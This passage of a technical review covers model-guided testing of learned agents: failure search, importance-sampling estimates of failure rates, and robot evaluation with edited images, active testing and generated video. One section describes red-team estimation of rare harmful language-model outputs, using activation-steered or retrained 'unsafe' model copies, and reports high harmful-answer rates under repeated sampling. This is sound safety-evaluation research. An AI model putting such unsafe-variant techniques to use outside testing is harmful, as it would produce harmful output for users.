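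By this measure, the genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures had an entropy of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for the hill climber's 11. In Parking, Biagiola and Tonella also grouped the failures by configuration, and the genetic algorithm's 27 failures had an entropy of 0.02, compared with 0.93 for the hill climber's 13. They therefore recommend the hill climber, even though it finds fewer failures. An engineer would probably learn more from the hill climber's 11 varied driving failures than from 42 nearly identical ones.

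The number of groups can affect which method looks more diverse. Biagiola and Tonella chose one number for each comparison, using a standard score for how well separated the groups are. Xu and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 40. With ranking, DREAMTEST's novel failures covered the most groups in Parking and Humanoid for almost every number tried. In driving, several older models covered more groups than DREAMTEST when there were few groups, but DREAMTEST covered the most when there were many.

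The groups also don't correspond exactly to defects. To compare runs of different lengths, both studies padded the shorter ones with zeros, so two crashes with the same cause can look different if one happens later. Xu and colleagues also describe each driving failure only by the car's distance from the middle of the road, so two cars that drift off in the same way at quite different bends may end up in the same group. Someone still has to look at the failures to decide what needs repair.

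#### Searching for variety directly

INDAGO selects for the highest predicted risk, and its tests vary only because its searches start from different points. INDAGO-Nexus, the tool in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, uses a genetic algorithm that scores each candidate on both its predicted risk and its difference from the tests already selected.

Usually no candidate is best on both scores, so the algorithm keeps the ones that no other candidate beats on both and chooses one of them to test. It can choose the candidate with the highest predicted risk, or the "knee point", where improving one score further would make the other much worse. Suppose three candidates have risks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 and differences of 1, 6 and 7. The second is the knee point, because switching to the first would raise the risk by only 0.05 but lower the difference by 5, and switching to the third would raise the difference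 by only 1 but lower the risk by 0.40.

In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure than INDAGO's genetic algorithm (a median of 7 compared with 5) but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds compared with 3, but its results varied widely between repetitions, with an interquartile range of 6 kinds. In Humanoid, both tools found only one kind.

Choosing the knee point sometimes also increased the total number of failures. In one Parking comparison, knee-point tests produced 10 failures of 7 kinds, while the tests with the highest predicted risk produced 7 failures of 4 kinds. This is further evidence against relying on the model's top choice, although in driving, the highest-risk tests found more failures than the knee-point tests.

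*The Pursuit of Diversity* also reports that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO. INDAGO's time to the first failure hardly varied across its 50 repetitions, which suggests that it searched for a fixed time before each test. The difference may therefore come from INDAGO-Nexus's rule for ending a search early when it stops improving.

INDAGO-Nexus also starts from training failures, and the failure counts include repeats of them. The median of 50 failures in one driving setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many were already in the log. When Xu and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus in Parking and counted only novel failures, it found 5.7 in 50 runs, about the same as the 5.4 found by INDAGO's genetic algorithm with a single classifier.

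### Filling a grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of tests that lead to different behaviour, instead of the single most dangerous test. The tester chooses a few measurements and divides their possible values into a grid. The search then tries to fill each cell with the best test it can find for those values.

For their maze agent, Bhatt and colleagues measured the number of wall squares and the average length of the agent's path, which gave a grid of 41,472 cells (256 by 162). Any solvable maze counted as a good test. The mazes in which the agent never reached its goal lie along one edge of the grid, where the path length equals the time limit.

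Their method, DSAGE, fills the grid in a loop:

1. **Start.** Run the agent in some random mazes and train the model on the results.
2. **Exploit.** Use the model to fill an empty grid with predictions. Take mazes from the grid, change ten squares in each, predict where the new mazes belong, and keep those that fill an empty cell or improve on the maze already there. In each round of the loop, this step makes about 1.5 million predictions.
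3. **Simulate.** Take one maze from each block of 8 by 6 cells, run the agent in it, and enter it in a second grid according to what the agent actually did.
4. **Retrain.** Add the new results to the training data, retrain the model, and return to step 2 with a new empty grid of predictions.

DSAGE needed to test about 34,000 mazes to fill the grid as well as the same search without a model did with 100,000. For the program that plays Super Mario levels, DSAGE needed about 2,500 levels to match what the search without a model did with about 5,800. By the end, DSAGE had filled 40% of the maze grid and 30% of the Mario grid. Random generation did much worse, and in Mario it covered almost none of the grid.

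At 50 runs per maze, the 34,000 mazes still required about 1.7 million runs. That many is practical in a small grid world but not in a realistic driving simulator, let alone on a real robot.

A search that uses a poor model can also do worse than one that uses no model. Without the predicted visits to each square and the rule of testing one level per block, the model-based search needed all 10,000 of its Mario tests to reach a score that the search with no model reached in 5,800.

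Bhatt and colleagues didn't count failures, so we can't tell whether this search finds them faster than ranking does. Its advantage is showing where the agent's behaviour changes in ways a tester might not expect. The agent got stuck in the top half of a maze with very few walls and never reached the goal, but it solved another maze full of obstacles and dead ends. A tester who assumed that more walls meant a higher risk of failure would probably have missed the first maze.

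### When a search finds the model's mistakes

Any search for high scores will find both dangerous configurations and ones that the model wrongly rates as dangerous. A more extensive search can find more of these errors.

Suppose one configuration in 10,000 is harmless but gets a score of 0.99, and no dangerous configuration scores above 0.9. A pool of 3,000 random configurations contains 0.3 of these false alarms on average, so ranking the pool and running the top 50 usually wastes at most one run. A hill climber, which keeps changing a configuration until the score stops rising, may reach a false alarm every time and waste all 50 runs.

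Bhatt and colleagues measured how inaccurate a model's predictions can be for the mazes a search finds with it. After a complete DSAGE run, they used the model to fill one more grid and then tested all the mazes in it. Only 0.06% belonged in the exact cell the model had predicted, and 4.6% were in the surrounding block of 8 by 6 cells. In Mario, 2.0% of levels were in the exact cell and 23.3% were nearby. An exact match is hard to get in a grid of 41,472 cells, but the typical maze was about 54 cells from its predicted position.

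Many mazes that the model had placed in different cells also belonged in the same one. When Bhatt and colleagues tested every maze in the grid, only 47% ended up in a cell of their own. Testing one maze from each block raised this to 97% and wasted far fewer runs.

Some of the weaker models in the comparison by Xu and colleagues also did worse with a more powerful search. In Parking, the radial basis function network led to 1.9 novel failures with ranking but only 0.3 with the genetic algorithm, fewer than random testing found. In Humanoid, the number with Kriging dropped from 8.4 to 3.8. False alarms may not fully explain these drops, because the searches may also have found known failures again, which don't count as novel.

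Choosing from larger pools of candidates worked better in the 2018 experiments, but those pools contained only random draws from the ordinary distribution, and the model had learned from many similar examples. A hill climber can move to combinations that rarely occur in random draws, where the model has had few examples to learn from.

Averaging several models should reduce these false alarms. In Humanoid, going from one DREAMTEST model to ten raised the genetic algorithm's result from 8.9 to 21.4 and ranking's from 12.7 to 21.5. The genetic algorithm gained more, as expected if it had been finding more of the single model's mistakes. But averaging can't prevent repeats, and the genetic algorithm's result fell from 5.6 to 3.8 in driving.

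Frequent retraining, as in DSAGE, also helps. Bhatt and colleagues found that most of the gain came from correcting the model's errors, not from the extra training itself. INDAGO and DREAMTEST instead propose all their tests using a fixed model, so a false alarm in an early test doesn't prevent the same mistake in later ones.

### Searching without a model

A search can avoid a model's prediction errors by running the real agent on every candidate test. MDPFuzz (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) does this. It is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters test inputs and checks for failures. It also estimates which situations earlier tests have covered, so that it can favour tests that reach new ones.

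Xu and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with the other methods, using a version that Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues had rewritten for a 2024 replicability study. In 50 Parking runs, MDPFuzz found an average of 0.5 novel failures, and so did random testing. Without its coverage estimate, MDPFuzz found 0.7, so the estimate made no useful difference in Parking. MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure in driving and no more than four in Humanoid.

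Fifty runs is a hard test for a fuzzer, though, because it has to learn about the agent from its own results, while the model-based methods started with thousands of logged runs. The comparison is fair for a tester who has such a log and can make only 50 new runs. With many thousands of runs, a fuzzer would have much more to learn from, and we can infer little from this experiment about how well it would do.

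## Estimating how often the agent fails

When Xu and colleagues ran the 50 roads that ten DREAMTEST models ranked highest, the car failed on 24% of them. Better models would have raised that figure even with the same car, so it doesn't measure how often the car fails in ordinary use. To estimate that rate from guided tests, the tester has to reweight each failure by how much the search favoured its configuration, as in the earlier example with hairpins.

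Reweighting only works if the tester knows how likely each configuration was to be picked. If the tester ranks roads and runs only those above a cut-off, the rest have practically no chance of being tested, and reweighting can't account for their failures. A hill climber could reach a wide range of roads, but nobody can calculate the probability of each one. To estimate a failure rate, testers therefore draw configurations at random, using the model's scores to make risky ones more likely while still giving the others some chance.

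### The importance-sampling estimator

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that configuration *x* comes up in ordinary use, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the tester's draw picks it. Statisticians call *q* the proposal. The tester draws *n* configurations from *q*, runs the agent on each, and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ, where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if the agent fails on run *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

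The estimate is unbiased if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every configuration that can occur and on which the agent can fail. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true failure rate. The tester picks a given configuration with probability *q*(*x*), the agent fails on it with probability *f*(*x*), and the failure counts *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Multiplying the three gives *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*), which is what that configuration contributes to the true failure rate. The proposal *q*(*x*) cancels, so the estimate stays unbiased however bad the model behind the proposal is. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects only the method's efficiency, not its correctness, as long as the predictions stay clear of zero.

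The most efficient proposal is the one whose estimates vary least between repetitions. They show that it is

*q*(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*) √*f*(*x*)

If the agent is 100 times as likely to fail on one configuration as on another, the tester should favour the first by a factor of 10.

The proof is short. Let *u* = *w*(*x*)*c* be what a single run adds to the sum. The average of *u* is the true failure rate for any valid proposal, so its variance is smallest when the average of *u*² is smallest. Since *c* is either 0 or 1, *c*² equals *c*, and averaging over the chance events within a run gives

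average of *u*² = average of (*w*(*x*) √*f*(*x*))²

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For draws from *q*, the average of *w*(*x*)√*f*(*x*) equals the average of √*f*(*x*) in ordinary use, which doesn't depend on *q*. For any proposal, the average of *w*(*x*)²*f*(*x*) is therefore at least the square of that average. The two are equal when *w*(*x*)√*f*(*x*) is the same for every configuration, which happens when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*).

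The square root appears because the same configuration can give different results on different runs. If each configuration always gave the same result, *f*(*x*) would be 0 or 1, so the square root would change nothing and the best proposal would pick only configurations that fail.

The tester doesn't know *f*(*x*), so the model's prediction *m*(*x*) takes its place. The procedure is then:

1. Draw a configuration from the ordinary distribution.
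2. Keep it with probability √*m*(*x*). Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent on the configuration. If it fails, add 1/√*m*(*x*) to a running total.
4. After *T* runs, divide the total by *T*. Multiply the result by the average of √*m*(*x*) over a large new sample of ordinary configurations.

Step 2 is rejection sampling. The tester draws a configuration with probability *p*(*x*) and keeps it with probability √*m*(*x*), so the kept configurations follow the intended proposal distribution. This requires a generator that samples from *p*(*x*), but no formula for it. Each discarded configuration requires one prediction and no run of the agent. Uesato and colleagues also allow powers of *m*(*x*) other than the square root. A smaller power makes the probabilities of keeping different configurations more even, which may work better if the model underestimates risks.

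### What it saved in 2018

Uesato and colleagues repeated each method many times to find how many runs it needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate. For driving, the guided method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000, which is more than the humanoid's training took.

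A factor of 3 is a loose standard. If the true rate is one fall in 110,000 runs, any estimate from one in 330,000 to one in 37,000 meets it. Random testing can meet it with about five falls, roughly the number expected in 510,000 runs. The guided method also did better than random testing under stricter and looser standards.

Random tests, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, gave the true failure rates to within about 5% and 20% respectively, at two standard errors. Such a check is possible in a simulator where each test takes little compute, but a tester who could run that many tests wouldn't need the guided method.

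They also used the method to choose the most reliable of the 50 humanoid versions they had saved during training. After each batch of runs, they picked the version with the lowest estimated failure rate, breaking ties at random. With random testing, 36 of the 50 versions had not fallen once by the end, so the final choice among those 36 was random. This many ties is expected, because if the 500,000 runs were split evenly, each version got 10,000, and a version that falls once in 110,000 runs has a 91% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall.

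The guided method soon made the weaker versions fall, and the version it picked was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. The true advantage may be larger, because two versions never fell in the 160,000 runs used as ground truth, and Uesato and colleagues counted them as falling once in 160,000 runs. Establishing the ground truth took 8 million runs in total and 231 days of processor time.

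### When the model misses a region

Suppose an agent's configurations fall into three regions, A, B and C, and the model is right about A and B but badly wrong about C.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary cases | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| True failure rate | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Model's prediction | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| Failures per 10,000 ordinary runs | 0.001 | 1 | 5 |
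| Share of guided runs | 23.8% | 76.2% | 0.024% |
| Weight of one failure | 4.15 | 0.013 | 4.15 |

The true failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, and five of those six failures are in region C. The square-root rule, applied to the model's predictions, places only one guided run in about 4,150 in that region. The estimator is still unbiased because the proposal gives every region some chance of being sampled.

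In a test of 1,000 guided runs, the chance of never entering region C is (1 − 0.00024)^1000, or about 79%. If no run enters region C, the tester sees about eight failures, all in region B, and estimates a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. The standard error from these runs is typically about 0.36 in 10,000, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 in 10,000. The true rate is about 14 standard errors above the estimate.

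The other 21% of tests are also inaccurate. In about half of them, the agent passes in region C, and the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000. If the agent fails there once, that failure alone adds about 42 in 10,000 to the estimate, making it seven times too high. The estimates average 6 in 10,000 across all tests, as the theory predicts, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to that.

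Random testing does better here. In 1,000 random runs, the tester has a 63% chance of entering region C at least once. The tester still has a 55% chance of seeing no failures, but in that case the rule from the start of this report gives a loose but correct 95% upper limit of 3/1,000, or 30 in 10,000. The guided estimates also vary nearly twice as much between repetitions as the random ones, with a standard deviation of 14 in 10,000 compared with 8 in 10,000.

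If the model had been right about region C, about 35% of the guided runs would have gone there. The estimated failure rate would then have been 6 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.6 in 10,000. Random testing would have needed about 160,000 runs to match that precision, 160 times as many as guided testing. The model's one wrong prediction, which covers a thousandth of all cases, makes guided testing worse than random testing.

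### Why the error bar looks fine

The tester calculates the error bar from the runs in the test, so the error bar can't reflect a region that none of those runs entered. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the general pattern. A poor proposal produces many failures with moderate weights, whose spread looks reassuring, before it produces the failures that are most likely in ordinary use. Until the test is large enough, the estimator in effect measures the probability of a smaller event, which in the example is failing outside region C.

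Testers often stop when the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that this check is unsound in principle. However hard the problem is, the estimated variance is very likely to fall below the tolerance within a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance. The number in the proof is so large that the theorem doesn't show how often the check misleads people in practice. But the paper also gives a simple example in which the estimated error stays small while the real error is large.

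They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, and accepting the estimate only if this share is small on average, say below 1%. This check catches many bad proposals, though they give a counterexample. It would also miss the problem in the worked example. In a test that never enters region C, the weights add up to about 1,000 and the largest is 4.15, or 0.4% of the total.

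*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured such an underestimate in a problem with two separate failure regions. A standard adaptive method, which fitted a single bell curve to the failures, found only one of the regions. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, though its reported relative error was less than 5% in most cases.

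### How far the reply on coverage reaches

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the model underestimates the risk of some configurations, a limited number of runs will often give too low an estimate of the failure rate. They mainly reply that guided testing is still a large improvement, because random testing often has little chance of revealing any failure in a practical number of runs. This is convincing for finding failures but less so for estimating their rate, because a random test that finds no failures still gives a valid upper limit on the rate. This is one reason to include some random runs in a guided test.

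They also take their results as evidence of good coverage, because the estimates would have varied enormously if the tests had badly undersampled any kind of failure. This is good evidence for the two tasks they studied, because they repeated the tests many times and compared the results with millions of random runs. Someone with a single guided test and no ground truth can't do either. An estimate could also miss 60% of all failures and still fall within the factor of 3, so the results don't rule out gaps in coverage.

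They add that a model trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. But any factor shared by all the predictions cancels out, so overestimation helps only if it is greatest where the model would otherwise miss a danger. The logs don't guarantee this. In Xu and colleagues' Parking log, about 30% of the configurations on which the finished agent failed were recorded as passes, and such records teach a model to predict low risk where the finished agent fails.

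The nearest-neighbour model used for the humanoid is a better safeguard because it predicts a risk of about one half for configurations unlike any in the log. If region C were missing from the log, it would send about a third of the runs there. But if the log held a hundred passes by earlier versions in region C, it would predict a low risk there, and the gap would remain.

### An upper bound in place of an estimate

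Arief and colleagues avoid underestimating the failure rate by calculating a figure that should, if anything, be too high. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first runs the system on configurations that include many failures and trains a classifier on the results. It then adjusts the classifier's threshold until every configuration in the "safe" region is milder than one the system passed. Finally, it uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a configuration falls outside that region. This counts every configuration outside the region as a failure, including some that may be harmless.

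One test of Deep-PrAE used a simulated car that follows another car for a minute. The lead car changes its throttle at random every four seconds, so each configuration consists of 15 numbers. Random testing found no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Random testing would take an estimated 3.7 months to check this. On a separate random-walk problem, Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

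The guarantee depends on failures being monotone, meaning that if the system fails on one configuration, it also fails on every more extreme one. This is plausible for a lead car that brakes increasingly hard, and Arief and colleagues plotted slices of the configuration space that are consistent with it. The assumption is false for the maze agent that got stuck among very few walls but found its way through a maze full of obstacles. For an agent like that, the "safe" region could contain failures, and the bound could be too low.

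### Learned proposals since 2018

Other researchers have tried to build proposals that reach every failure region. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, learn proposals that depend on the system's state at each step. They combine several proposals so that one can cover failures another misses, and report better accuracy than several older methods on a control task. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) moves the search into learned coordinates, where a proposal wastes fewer runs on the space between failure regions, and applies this to simulated racing and aircraft collision avoidance.

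*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses a mixture of proposals and pushes them apart during training so that they don't all concentrate on the same failures. It gave accurate and stable estimates on test problems with several failure regions, without needing any known failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes some of the ordinary distribution into a model-guided proposal, which limits how large any importance weight can become.

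#### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers can estimate how often it gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. To do this, they sample answers, rather than configurations, from a proposal distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an unsafe version of the model as the proposal, made by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful behaviour. Testers sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

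Testing a model only once per request can greatly underestimate its risk. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Angell and colleagues' method matched the results of such large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

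Some of their figures are too small to check this way. They put the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, at 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a reworded version. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm the first figure, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The figure may be correct, but a tester would get a similarly small figure if the unsafe version had produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never give and had missed the more likely ones.

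Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) could check much smaller probabilities because they mostly studied a simple event, whether a particular token (a word or part of a word) appears in a text. The model assigns that token a probability at every step of an ordinary text, even if the token never appears, so they could calculate accurate reference values down to about 1 in a billion. Their proposal is a copy of the language model, retrained to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

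For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, using 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

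Yang and colleagues also explain why a model that is good for finding failures may be poor for estimating their rate. To estimate the rate, the signal that guides the proposal needs high recall, because it has to cover every important way the failure can happen, while low precision only wastes samples. Biagiola and Tonella were searching for failures, so they reasonably preferred precision. Yang and colleagues also warn that testers cannot be sure from a test's weights that it has covered every path to failure.

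Long outputs make this harder, because the weight of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal makes each token of some text 10% less likely than the original model does, the weight is about 190 after 50 tokens, the length of the longest texts in the systematic tests. After 1,000 tokens, it would have 46 digits. An agent's run can easily be that long, so results on short texts don't show that the method would work for agents.

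*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over input texts often finds no text that triggers the rarest events, and then estimates their probability as zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a learned proposal. They periodically move more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likelier to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than random sampling gives. The method would still give little of the budget to an answer that looks harmless until its last few words.

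## Testing robots when every trial is physical

Testing a real robot takes people's time as well as the robot's. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the robot agent OpenVLA in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work, or about two and a half minutes per run. Someone has to watch each run and put the objects back afterwards, and the objects never end up in exactly the same place. Robotics papers usually report fewer than 15 runs per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

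Learned agents still often fail at controlling robot arms, so a few runs are usually enough to find a failure. It's much harder to find out which conditions they fail in, because lighting, camera position, table height and the objects on the table can all vary, and each combination is a separate condition. Twenty runs in one condition measure its success rate with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so comparing a dozen conditions takes 240 runs even at that low precision.

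Testers also lack the training logs that INDAGO and DREAMTEST rely on. Most of these agents learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, so the data contains hardly any failures. Researchers have tried three other sources of information for the performance model: a few dozen physical runs, generated video of what the robot would see, and the agent's reaction to altered images.

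### Predicting failures from edited images

Majumdar and colleagues made their predictions about the robot arm with a method called RoboART, which works as follows:

1. Choose a change, such as blue lighting or a laptop on the table.
2. Take camera images from the start of ordinary runs and have an image-editing model make the change in each one. The editor produces four versions, and a second model, which handles both images and text, picks the best or discards the image if none of them fits.
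3. Feed each edited image to the agent and record its internal representation, the list of numbers from which its network works out what to do.
4. Measure how far this representation is from those of the most similar ordinary images. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, averaged over the nearest five or ten images.
5. Flag the image as an anomaly if the distance is above a threshold.

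The predicted success rate under condition *f* is then

*R*(*f*) ≈ 1 − *α*(*f*)

where *α*(*f*) is the share of edited images that RoboART flags. The threshold comes from ordinary images that the agent did not train on. RoboART sets it so that the share of these images it flags equals the agent's known failure rate. The two agents in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, so the threshold flagged about 35% of ordinary images. If it flagged 80 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate would be 20%.

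The idea is plausible for an agent that learned by imitation, since it has no demonstrations to follow in a scene unlike any it has seen. But the threshold matches only the overall failure rate, and the procedure doesn't check whether the flagged ordinary images came from the runs that failed.

#### The physical trials

Majumdar and colleagues tested two agents that had learned to grasp objects on a table from more than 3,000 demonstrations. One agent combined conventional motion planning with learned control, and the other used learned control alone. Each agent ran at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, for a total of more than 500 trials. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, two rubbish bins, a laptop, a candle, a person standing close to the table, and a different table height.

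| | Agent with motion planning | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real results | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error using real images of each condition | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation using real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors in the first row as roughly within the noise of measuring a success rate from 20 runs. That is fair for the first agent, because even perfect predictions would differ from such measurements by up to about 0.09 on average. The second agent's error is twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

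The last two rows come from a check that used real images from the start of the trials instead of edited ones. The predictions were no better overall, which suggests that unrealistic editing wasn't the main problem. The comparison is rough, though, because there were only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

The table-height result is the best argument for the method. Raising or lowering the table a few centimetres cut the agent's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter much more. This would have been hard to guess, because the demonstrations had objects in many positions, which might seem to prepare the agent better for a small change in height than for a person nearby.

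#### Retraining on the predicted weaknesses

Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for the first agent: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. Each set took about an hour to collect. After retraining, the agent's success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions, and two to five times as high under other lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

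They don't report a comparison with an agent retrained on the same number of demonstrations from other conditions, so part of the gain may come from more varied data. Liao and colleagues, however, found on a different robot that the places where their agent scored worst were not the best places to collect extra demonstrations. At some points, the agent did worse after retraining.

#### What the first image leaves out

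RoboART uses only images from the start of a run, so it can't detect anything they don't show. If someone replaced a toy with a much heavier one that looked the same, the prediction wouldn't change. It also can't account for an object slipping halfway through the lift. The image edits have flaws too. Changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows, and because RoboART edits each camera's image separately, a new object can have a different shape in each view.

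The tester also has to think of each condition before RoboART can assess it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching in rounds, starting with a few conditions and adding others similar to those with the worst predicted performance.

### Choosing the next trial

After each physical run, active testing refits the performance model on the results and uses it to choose the next run. The rule for choosing is called an acquisition function. Testers of language-model agents use similar methods to choose benchmark tasks.

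#### Relating tasks by their descriptions

*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied this to several agents and many tasks at once. An agent that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange, so the paper's model uses each task's written description to predict results on tasks that nobody has run. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar numbers.

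At first, this similarity depended too much on nouns, so picking up milk came out as more similar to pouring milk than to picking up a shrimp. Anwar and colleagues therefore encoded the verb separately and gave it a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the whole description.

Their acquisition function favours runs about which different versions of the performance model disagree:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

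Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a pass-or-fail result it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose ten versions of the model all give a task a 50% chance of success. Their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each individual prediction, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If five versions instead predict certain success and five predict certain failure, the average is still 50%, but a single run will show which five are wrong. Each individual prediction now has 0 bits of entropy, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

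They also divide the gain by a number that grows with the effort of switching tasks, because rearranging the scene often takes longer than running the robot. A slightly less informative run can therefore be the better choice if it uses the objects already on the table.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method by replaying existing results, including those of five agents on 81 real-robot tasks and four agents on 29. Task descriptions improved the predictions most in the 81-task set, where many tasks differed only in the object, and much less in the 29-task set. Choosing runs by information gain estimated the average score on each task more accurately than choosing them at random, often with less effort, but predicted the full spread of outcomes only slightly better. The 81-task set is also weak evidence about that spread, because each agent had tried each task only once, so the researchers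 had to assume how much its score would vary.

#### Relating positions, heights and camera angles

Liao and colleagues studied a single agent in more detail. Their robot arm had to pick up a block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, using three table heights and three camera positions, and ran the robot in every configuration it could reach. This took 2,331 runs of about a minute each, nearly 39 hours in all. They could then simulate a tester who had only 100 runs for each task and measure how closely the tester's model matched the full results.

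Both kinds of tester started with 30 random runs. One then continued at random, while the other used an acquisition function to choose its runs. Liao and colleagues tried six combinations of performance model and acquisition function. One model was a Gaussian process (also called Kriging), which learns separately how much each factor matters and whose predictions become less certain further from the configurations already tested. The best combination was an ensemble of neural networks with the information-gain rule that Anwar and colleagues used.

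Active testing typically reached the random tester's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer runs out of 100. On a measure that also accounted for the uncertainty in the model's predictions, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of model, because the random tester always used a Gaussian process. Liao and colleagues also call random testing a strong baseline, and not every active method beat it. On this robot, active testing saved 20 to 40 minutes per task. The saving would matter much more where each run takes an hour or can damage something.

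Table height had the smallest effect of the three factors. This seems to contradict the RoboART result, but this agent had trained on tables one inch higher and one inch lower than the new one. Liao and colleagues warn that how sensitive an agent looks to a factor depends on how far the tester changes it.

#### An accurate map is not a search for the worst case

Both studies aim to predict performance accurately across all the configurations, which requires different runs from a search for the worst failures. Suppose the robot always drops the block in one corner of the table. After a few runs there, the versions of the model all predict failure, the information gain drops to nearly zero, and the tester moves on. A tester looking for failures would keep testing there to find out how far the problem extends.

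The accuracy measure also gives little weight to small areas of failure. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.40 across 804 configurations scored from 0 to 2, predicting full marks for eight configurations where the robot scores nothing raises the error only to about 0.45. Anwar and colleagues say that finding the worst tasks would need a different sampling strategy, which they leave to future work. One option is to keep the same model but test the configuration with the lowest plausible score under the model.

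### Running the agent inside a generated video

A world model can replace the physical robot in a test. The tester gives the world model a starting image, the agent chooses an action, and the world model generates the next images. The agent chooses its next action from those images, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Unlike DREAMTEST, which imitates the agent's actions, this method has the real agent choose them.

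In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of an agent on five tasks. The predictions ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team also edited the starting images, as in RoboART. For the strongest version of the agent, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar toys on the table would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up the most. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a rising straight line. The videos also showed why the agent failed, as when it reached for a banana after being told to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

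Generated video also lets testers try situations that would be dangerous to set up. When the team's simulated robot was told to grab a red block, it touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still in the way. The team rebuilt such scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The team gives examples but doesn't report how many predicted dangers turned out to be real, so we can't tell how often these warnings are false. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

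#### How well the success rates agree

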